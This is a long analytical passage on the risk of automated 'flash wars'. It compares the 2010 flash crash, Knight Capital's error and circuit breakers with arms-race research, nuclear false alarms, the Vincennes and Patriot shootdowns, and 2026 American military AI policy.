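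The causes are still disputed. Waddell & Reed, the fund company behind the sell order, denied that its trading was disruptive, as the trade publication FOW reported in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The data company Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that could trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that half of its orders could. In his Foreign Policy article, Scharre also mentions spoofing, in which a trader tries to mislead other people's programs, usually by placing orders the trader intends to cancel.

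These disputes have lasted for years, even though investigators could see who bought what and when. After a fight between two navies' uncrewed boats, each government would have only its own records, and perhaps only hours to decide what had happened.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million through a mistake in its own software. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

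Knight was updating the system that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The accident took several steps:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They did not retest the function, which could no longer tell when to stop.
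3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work.
4. On August 1, orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

The system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

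Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that referred to the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as trading began. They could not tell where it came from, because the account combined trades from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged. While the system kept trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old function then started on those servers too.

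Knight's staff quickly noticed that something was wrong but took too long to understand the fault, and one of their attempts to fix it made things worse. They also had no rule for when to disconnect the system. People who warn of flash wars usually assume that machines will act too fast for anyone to notice, but an officer who does notice a missile battery firing strangely may face the same choice between looking for the fault and switching off the defence.

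Competition may have given Knight a reason to hurry. The New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, and Knight wanted its customers to be able to take part from the start. A firm that missed the launch would presumably have risked losing business to its rivals. The SEC had approved the program only on July 3, and Knight began installing its code on July 27.

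But the SEC does not list haste or rivalry as a cause. Power Peg had been defective for seven years, and Knight's controls had been inadequate for at least a year. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in live trading, and it fixed that fault without reviewing its controls more broadly. The Knight case is therefore only weak evidence that competition leads to weak checks, though it is strong evidence that weak checks lead to accidents.

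The Knight case also differs from the 2010 crash because one company's error caused most of the damage, and that company bore most of the loss. Between two armed forces, a fault like Knight's could cause the first mistaken shot, while the 2010 crash is more like the exchange of fire that might follow.

### What circuit breakers do

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when a price moves too far. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains that exchanges often set several limits, so that reaching one brings the next into effect. Other safeguards last only seconds, such as the one that paused the E-mini in 2010. It guards against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

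During a pause, people and slower programs have time to notice a bargain and place orders to buy. This seems to have worked in 2010, since the E-mini stopped falling as soon as it reopened. But this was a single pause, and some recovery might have come without it. The fall in individual shares also showed the limits of halting one market among many. After the official report, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to adopt uniform procedures across all markets.

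Circuit breakers have since stopped trading many times. On August 24, 2015, after China devalued its currency, more than 1,200 went off across American exchanges, and Scharre takes this as evidence that they contain crashes without preventing them. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, markets in several countries halted repeatedly. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers nine of these events in six countries. Hui Chen of MIT asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many pauses were necessary when the bad news was real. A pause can interrupt a loop between trading programs, but it does not reduce the damage a pandemic does.

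China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The market reached both limits on January 4 and 7, and regulators dropped the rule that week. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts added to volatility and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

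One likely reason is what economists call the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, and this selling makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds in a mathematical model that volatility rises sharply as the market nears the level that triggers a halt, and its data support this. Whether investors gain or lose overall from circuit breakers depends on why they trade. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that triggering halts at high volatility instead of at a particular price would reduce the side effects.

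An agreed pause in fighting could have a magnet effect too. Suppose Blue and Red agree that all uncrewed boats will hold fire for an hour once they have fired ten shots between them. After the eighth shot, each side has a reason to fire the last two before the other does. The losing side has an even stronger reason, because the pause would stop it from making up its losses. Triggering the pause after the first shot would weaken this incentive, but it would also stop the defender's boats from firing back in a real attack.

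### Where markets are safer than battlefields

An exchange can stop every trading program at once because all trades pass through its computers, whereas Blue can switch off its own boats but not Red's. Militaries can still limit themselves without an outside authority. Knight did not need a regulator's help to cap its orders automatically, and a navy can likewise limit how many shots a boat fires before an officer approves more. The cap costs Knight very little on an ordinary day, but the navy could lose a boat because of it in a real attack.

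Exchanges can also change the rules to make speed less valuable. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders normally accounted for about 34% of purchases made by accepting someone else's standing offer. Their share was 58% just before a price rise and 15% just after it, so being slightly faster than a rival clearly pays. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) describe the result as an arms race and propose that exchanges execute orders in frequent batches, so that a tiny lead in speed would no longer matter. No one can impose a similar rule on two hostile navies.

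A falling price eventually attracts buyers, because they can profit from shares that have become too cheap. War has no close equivalent to this incentive. Fear of further losses may restrain both sides, but nobody makes money by intervening when the fighting is at its worst.

Most financial damage is also reversible. In the 2010 crash, prices recovered in less than half an hour, and exchanges later cancelled extreme trades. Deaths in a flash war would be permanent, even if governments paid compensation for a sunken ship.

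Traders can also see the same prices and standing orders, though not who placed them. In April 2025, CME Group could track the E-mini's fragility almost in real time. Its *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* reports that standing orders in one mid-morning period fell 27% by March 31 from the week before, and a further 68% by April 7. Commanders have no comparable measure of how close two automated forces are to a chain reaction, because each side hides its sensors, rules and software from the other.

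### Where battlefields are safer

A trading program can send another order at almost no cost. Knight's system made four million trades before anyone stopped it, but a boat with 20 missiles can fire at most 20 in error before someone reloads it. Missiles are also slower than orders. (One mistaken missile may of course do more harm than a million mistaken trades.)

Weapons are also less tightly linked than securities. In 2010, arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to hundreds of securities within minutes because the prices depended on one another. One boat firing should not trigger another a thousand kilometres away unless both receive alerts from the same network. Militaries that join their sensors and weapons into such networks would lose some of the protection that separation provides. Cyber operations have little of this protection because attacks are easy to copy and networks span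 the world.

Switching systems off has opposite effects in markets and in war. When trading firms stop their programs during a crash, they remove buyers and prices can fall further, whereas a navy that stops its boats removes weapons from the fight.

### From one crash to the odds of a flash war

As with the runaway book price on Amazon, the programs in the 2010 crash followed their normal rules and together produced a result that none of their designers intended. This does not show that weapons would often interact this way. The frequency of market crashes cannot establish how often they would, because trading programs interact far more often than hostile weapons do.

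Suppose the chance of a runaway interaction were one in 1,000 on any day when rival systems operate together. A market open 250 days a year would average one runaway interaction every four years. Two navies whose automated boats come within range of each other on ten days a year would average one a century. If a crisis kept the boats in range for 100 days and raised the daily chance to one in 100, the navies could expect one during that crisis.

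These figures are invented. Real ones would have to come from encounters between armed forces, and studying more market crashes would not provide them.

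## The historical record of arms races, false alarms and automated weapons

The record of encounters between armed forces is long, but nearly all of it predates modern AI. Political scientists have counted arms races and wars back to 1816. Historians have reconstructed false warnings of nuclear attack, and military inquiries have examined automated weapons that shot down the wrong aircraft. Unlike the experiments, these cases involve people who had a great deal to lose. But the role of rivalry can differ between them. It may cause an error, raise the stakes, or merely be present when the error happens.

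### Do arms races end in war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 escalated to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. To measure an arms race, he fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending and multiplied the two growth rates. The product was meant to be high only if both states were arming quickly.

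Critics objected to how Wallace measured arms races and how he counted wars. He multiplied the two states' growth rates, so the score could be high even if only one state was racing. Growth of 20% a year on one side and 5% on the other gives the same score as 10% on both. He also counted each pair of opponents in a large war as a separate war. A war of three allies against two enemies counted as six, so the two world wars supplied much of his evidence. Morrow (1989) notes in *A Twist of Truth* that Wallace looked for arms races only before serious disputes, so he missed any race that did not lead to one.

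Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, counted the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 again. He required fast growth on both sides for an arms race and did not split large disputes into pairs of countries. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars had no arms race before them. Mike Horn made similar changes in 1984 but set different thresholds for growth. According to Morrow, at most 9 of 15 disputes escalated when Horn measured spending over six years, and 6 of 13 when he measured it over twelve.

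*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tried to settle the matter by combining Diehl's and Horn's measures with different lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. Sample also found that many races that Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

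| Count | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | about 13% |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, about six of the 53 disputes in the last row would be expected to lead to war. Fourteen did, which is too many to attribute to chance. The share of disputes that escalated is nearly the same as in Diehl's count, but his sample was too small to show a clear difference between disputes with and without arms races.

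Arms races and war could be this strongly associated even if arms races had no effect on the risk of war. Suppose that bitter enemies have 100 disputes, half of them after an arms race, and 20% end in war whether or not there was a race. Milder rivals have 200 disputes, 20 of them after a race, and 5% end in war either way. Across both groups, 16% of the disputes after a race end in war, compared with 8% of the others. Arms races appear to double the risk of war, but in this example hostility causes both the arming and the wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or, as in this example, spurious.

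In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) dealt with part of this problem by comparing only states that were already strategic rivals, between 1816 and 1993, and identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. This let them test the opposite theory, that a race prevents disputes by making war look too damaging. They found more disputes and more wars among rivals that raced, and no sign of deterrence. But some rivals are more hostile than others, so the comparison cannot prove that arming caused the disputes and wars. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence.

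Most wars start without an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the statistical study of war, found that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had overlooked others.

None of these researchers counted accidents. Their results give reason to think that arming against a rival is dangerous, but the danger could come entirely from deliberate decisions to fight.

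### The missile gap

Governments can race to catch up with a rival that is actually behind. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the country might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea with boasts, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after satellite photographs had allowed analysts to look for launch sites, they estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States.

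The US Air Force was in such a hurry during these years that it built bases for its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, while still testing it, a practice called concurrency. In 1963 and 1964, explosions destroyed four Atlas missiles in their silos while crews practised loading propellant. This episode nearly matches the first three steps of the argument. But liquid oxygen and kerosene are dangerous at any pace, so it is hard to say how many of the explosions a slower programme would have avoided.

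The United States kept building missiles even after the photographs gave it better information, and it had 1,000 of the newer Minuteman missiles by 1967. By then the programme had its own budgets and supporters.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes, satellites had not confirmed an attack and leaders decided against retaliation. Officers had doubted the warning from the start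 because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

A different kind of false alarm occurred the next year. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of June 3, 1980, from declassified documents that sometimes conflict. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and the Pentagon each had a screen showing NORAD's count of incoming missiles.

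| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
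| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a conference of command posts |
| 2:49 | He raises it to a threat conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | The Pacific airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the lines were working. A worn-out computer chip worth 47 cents caused the false alarm by inserting the digit 2 into that number at random.

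The officers also received data directly from satellites and some of the radars, none of which showed an attack. According to a Senate report, they were all convinced that the numbers on the screens were wrong, but the threat conference went ahead. Their checklists covered how to respond to a threat but not what to do when everyone thought the data was wrong. On June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers reappeared, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. It kept them there for 13 minutes after the command posts had agreed that there was no attack.

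The chip would presumably have worn out even if the two countries had been on better terms, but their rivalry determined how the officers responded, because SAC had written its procedures on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. Several steps still remained between starting engines and firing a missile. In the opinion column *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the Senate report to reject the claim that such warnings nearly led to war. He is probably right about June 1980, though the same alarm would have been harder to dismiss if Soviet missiles had been moving or American radars had been out of order.

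### Petrov's judgement

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He judged that it was not, partly because a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC 30 years later, as quoted by Arab News.

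Relations were much worse than in 1979. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in Europe could reach them within minutes. A warning that month was easier to believe and left less time for doubt. Rivalry clearly raised the stakes. It may also have contributed to the error, since Oko had been on full combat duty only since 1982, but an early start does not prove that anyone skipped a test that would have caught the problem.

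Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, could not have started one himself. If he had passed on the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to wait for ground-based radar, which would have shown no missiles. Because he judged the warning to be false, the later safeguards were never tested, and nobody knows how well they would have worked. He also assumed that the United States would not begin an attack with only a handful of missiles, and he could have been wrong.

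### Accidents with weapons kept on alert

Rivalry had a more direct effect on bomber accidents. During the 1960s, the US Air Force kept some of its nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Schelling had pointed out that keeping bombers in the air might lead to more crashes and still make war less likely.

In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs. In January 1968, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland, also with four on board. In both cases, conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The US Air Force flew armed bombers around the clock only because it feared a rival, and it ended these flights after the Thule crash.

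The political scientist Scott Sagan devotes a chapter of *The Limits of Safety* to Thule because of the bomber's task there. The base had a radar to detect Soviet missiles. If NORAD lost contact with the radar, it would need to know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had failed, so a B-52 circled overhead to report. The flights made it less likely that a broken cable would be mistaken for an attack, but they also put hydrogen bombs above the radar. If the aircraft had crashed into the base and one of its bombs had exploded, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

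Sagan found another example in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the take-off signal instead. Pilots had already started nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

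### Can organisations prevent such accidents?

Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives a reason to expect incidents like these. He argues that disasters are inevitable in organisations that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, as the fence alarm in Duluth did. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

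Other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations that had very few accidents for their level of danger. They concluded that, with effort, an organisation can be much safer than its parts. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their recommendations: independent backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant operation and training, learning from near misses, and practice with imagined failures.

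Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the theories and sided with Perrow. In a conference paper, also called *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safe such organisations can be. Backups often share a hidden weakness and fail together. Tight coupling spreads failures. Members of an organisation protect their own interests, which limits what it learns from accidents.

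The June 1980 alarms partly support each theory. SAC and the Pentagon had the kind of hidden weakness Sagan describes. Their screens were separate, but both depended on the same NORAD message, so the same chip made both show false attacks. The satellites and radars were independent and showed officers that nothing was coming, as reliability theorists would hope. The organisations also learned from the alarms. NORAD changed the message format, and before the end of June the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to confirm a warning before moving forces. But SAC had already repeated its alert on June 6, three days after the first false alarm.

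Neither theory makes it easy to predict which organisations will fail. A near miss cannot settle the argument if Perrow's supporters can treat it as proof of danger and their opponents can treat it as proof that the barriers work. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider the reliability researchers' findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems and recommend analysing the whole system instead. The most useful point in the dispute for understanding a race in AI weapons is that the habits reliability theorists admire take years of steady operation to build up, so an organisation that replaces its equipment every few months to match a rival may never acquire them.

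### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Aegis can engage targets automatically, but in this case the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis recorded the plane climbing and broadcasting a civilian identification code, but the crew told Rogers it was an F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. An operator had noted a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport. The large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it as a series of numbers on smaller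 displays.

The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" had led crew members to interpret what they saw as the attack they expected. The Navy disciplined nobody but accepted his advice to look at how the system displayed altitude.

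This is the reverse of automation bias, because the crew's reports were wrong even though the machine's data were right. More human control would have saved the airliner only if the people in control had been calmer or the screens clearer. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, showed that calm was possible when he followed the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

Rivalry did much to make the crew of the USS *Vincennes* expect an attack, though it did not damage the equipment. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the ship failed to defend itself. American captains in the Gulf therefore had a recent example of the danger of waiting. Iran called the shooting down of its airliner deliberate, the misreading the flash-war argument predicts, but it did not retaliate with a major attack.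 About two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted and much weaker than the United States, so its restraint is limited evidence of how a rival of equal strength would respond.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting wrong data. On March 23, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

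The British board of inquiry blamed several things. The computer's rules for recognising such a missile were very broad, because the designers had written them to cover weapons from all over the world, not just Iraq's. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could see less of the air traffic than other units. They had learned to react fast and trust the system, but had little training in spotting false alarms. If they had held their fire a little longer, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

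On April 2, a Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 fighter for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean for them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, and it fired once the launchers were ready. A person was involved, as in the Tornado case, but approved a step without understanding what the machine would do next.

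In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, compared the accidents with the number of opportunities for error. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very small chance of error each time would have produced a few shootdowns. The panel also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

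Rivalry affected the Patriot's use in Iraq in 2003 through its settings, though no arms race with Iraq had rushed it into service. Engineers and trainers had prepared for a much more capable enemy, whose missiles would have made any delay dangerous. Crews kept those habits in a war where Patriot batteries were the main danger to aircraft flying near them. The accidents did not escalate because the victims were on the same side as the crews, so their forces could ask what had happened.

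### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which Khrushchev offered a settlement. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. It was first seriously used during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, President Johnson used it to explain that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders would have had to guess why carrier aircraft were flying towards a war involving their allies.

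That message is good evidence that a hotline can deal with uncertainty about intent, though it does not show that Soviet forces would otherwise have attacked. A hotline also works only if leaders have time to use it, and neither the June 1980 alarms nor Petrov's lasted long enough for governments to have a considered exchange.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in May 1967. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks. Officers from the two sides also met every year to review complaints, away from diplomats and the press.

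US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He had access to the navy's reports and, as a hawk on Soviet matters, had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of an agreement with Moscow. Relations had improved for other reasons in 1972, which might explain some of the early decline. But that doesn't explain why incidents were still low in the first half of the 1980s, when relations were tense. The agreement did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that Moscow claimed.

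The two navies remained rivals throughout. They only had to agree that neither wanted a collision, without trusting each other's aims, and each could see whether the other kept its promises. Software settings are harder to check, which is a problem for the current AI talks between the United States and China (covered in the next section).

### A record that only survivors can keep

No nuclear false alarm has led to a nuclear exchange. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the absence of war between the great powers during the Cold War to successful, "sometimes barely successful", management of a constant danger, rather than to a low risk of war. Leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and knew roughly which actions would bring a nuclear response. If AI gives leaders less time to decide, the record of avoiding nuclear war becomes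 a less reliable guide to future risk.

There have been too few serious false alarms to show how likely one is to lead to war. Suppose there were 20. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 82%. If each had a 5% chance, it would still be 36%, so a record without a war is only weak evidence for the lower figure.

No one knows how many false alarms there were, either. Soviet officials kept Petrov's case secret until the 1990s. In 2012, more than three decades after the American alarms, Unredacted, a blog about declassified documents, reported that the Pentagon was still withholding pages about them. Even in the famous cases, some details are uncertain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of an attack on November 9, 1979. But NTI's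 *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report from the time, says officials did not consider that alert urgent enough to notify the top of government. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* links the call to June 3, 1980, instead.

The historical record omits some errors. Before June 1980, NORAD did not log when a computer or communications line sent out false data by itself, which its staff told Senate investigators happened two or three times a year. The record can also overstate the danger, because writers retell the frightening cases and ignore the routine ones. In 1979 and 1980, unusual signals led American command posts to hold 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year, and officers dismissed nearly all of the signals without an alert.

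The last bias would remain even if every archive were open. If a false alarm had started a nuclear war that destroyed the countries involved, their historians would not have survived to record it. Surviving historians would count no such wars whether the risk had been 1% or 50%. Records of shootdowns like those of 1988 and 2003 do not have this problem, since the institutions that investigate them survive. They are a better basis for estimating how often automated weapons fail, but not how often a failure would start a war between nuclear powers.

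## What governments' military AI strategies and agreements show

Governments use strategies and directives to explain why they want military AI and which checks they require before using it. These texts are good evidence of the motives officials admit to and the rules they set, but weaker evidence of what engineers and officers do. An official who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate a rival's progress, and a required test may never take place.

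### The American strategy of January 2026

The current American strategy is a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed it on January 9, 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system pursues the aims its users intend.

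Here a defence secretary adopts the first two steps of the argument as policy. Because there is a race, his staff must hurry, and because they must hurry, they should tolerate more doubt about how their systems behave. He ordered these changes:

| Area | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| Testing | Staff must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, including those in test and evaluation and in certification |
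| Approval | A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute |
| New models | Troops should have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release |
| Oversight | Monthly reports to senior officials must focus on how quickly the main projects deploy AI |
| Funding | Decisions should depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions |
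| Contracts | Suppliers of AI must accept "any lawful use" of their products |

The last of these led to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

A deadline can weaken testing without abolishing it. Suppose that a company releases a new model every 90 days and a thorough test takes 60. To meet the 30-day deployment target, testers must either do half the work or finish after troops have started using the model. In the second case, troops would use each version for the first 30 of its 90 days in service before testing was complete.

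Hegseth still wanted testing, in the form of constant experiments in the field with feedback "within days not years". Such experiments can reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss, but they suit some of his projects better than others. One project gives chatbots to the department's three million staff, who can usually ignore a bad answer. Another develops AI agents to support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack, where the first sign of a fault might be a strike on the wrong target.

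In a speech the same month, Hegseth said the department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy later adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy.

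The memo is less clear about the rivalry behind the hurry. Hegseth mentioned adversaries and an "AI arms race" but did not name China or Russia, at least outside the classified annexes. He wrote that American commercial innovation was fuelling the race and that the United States was already ahead. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a lead gives a competitor room to be careful, but Hegseth wanted to extend the American lead. His memo is therefore strong evidence that belief in a race produces haste, but it does not show that he was responding to a rival's actions.

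### An order to hurry and an order to test

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026), President Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors had deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He gave no evidence for the claim about competitors. Robert Work had raised such a rival as a possibility in 2016, but Trump presented it as a fact.

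Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. But Trump also required national security agencies to adopt only AI designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it, and asked for plans for an AI test range.

Other Pentagon rules add checks too. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since September 8, 2026, a person has had to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software. Developers must also test AI-written code about as rigorously as handwritten code. The department has therefore not loosened every check, even though its head says that speed wins.

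By contrast, Hegseth signed a memo on September 28 to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that a risk is low or manageable, officials will grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

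That last rule makes refusing more work than approving, so a doubtful official may approve. But a base that waits months for a working defence may lose people to a cheap drone, and in his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh that risk against the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

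### Who must approve an autonomous weapon?

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban such weapons, but designers must build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department must test them under realistic conditions.

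Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

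The under secretary for research and engineering now has two conflicting roles. He is one of the officials who can stop an autonomous weapon before development, and Hegseth has also put him in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. It is unclear whether the board could waive parts of the directive, because the directive is department policy, not statute, and Hegseth's January memo contains no exemption for it.

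Congress now requires the department to notify it within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The department must explain why it granted the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. Congress may learn of a waiver only after it has taken effect, but officials may grant fewer waivers if they know they will have to justify them.

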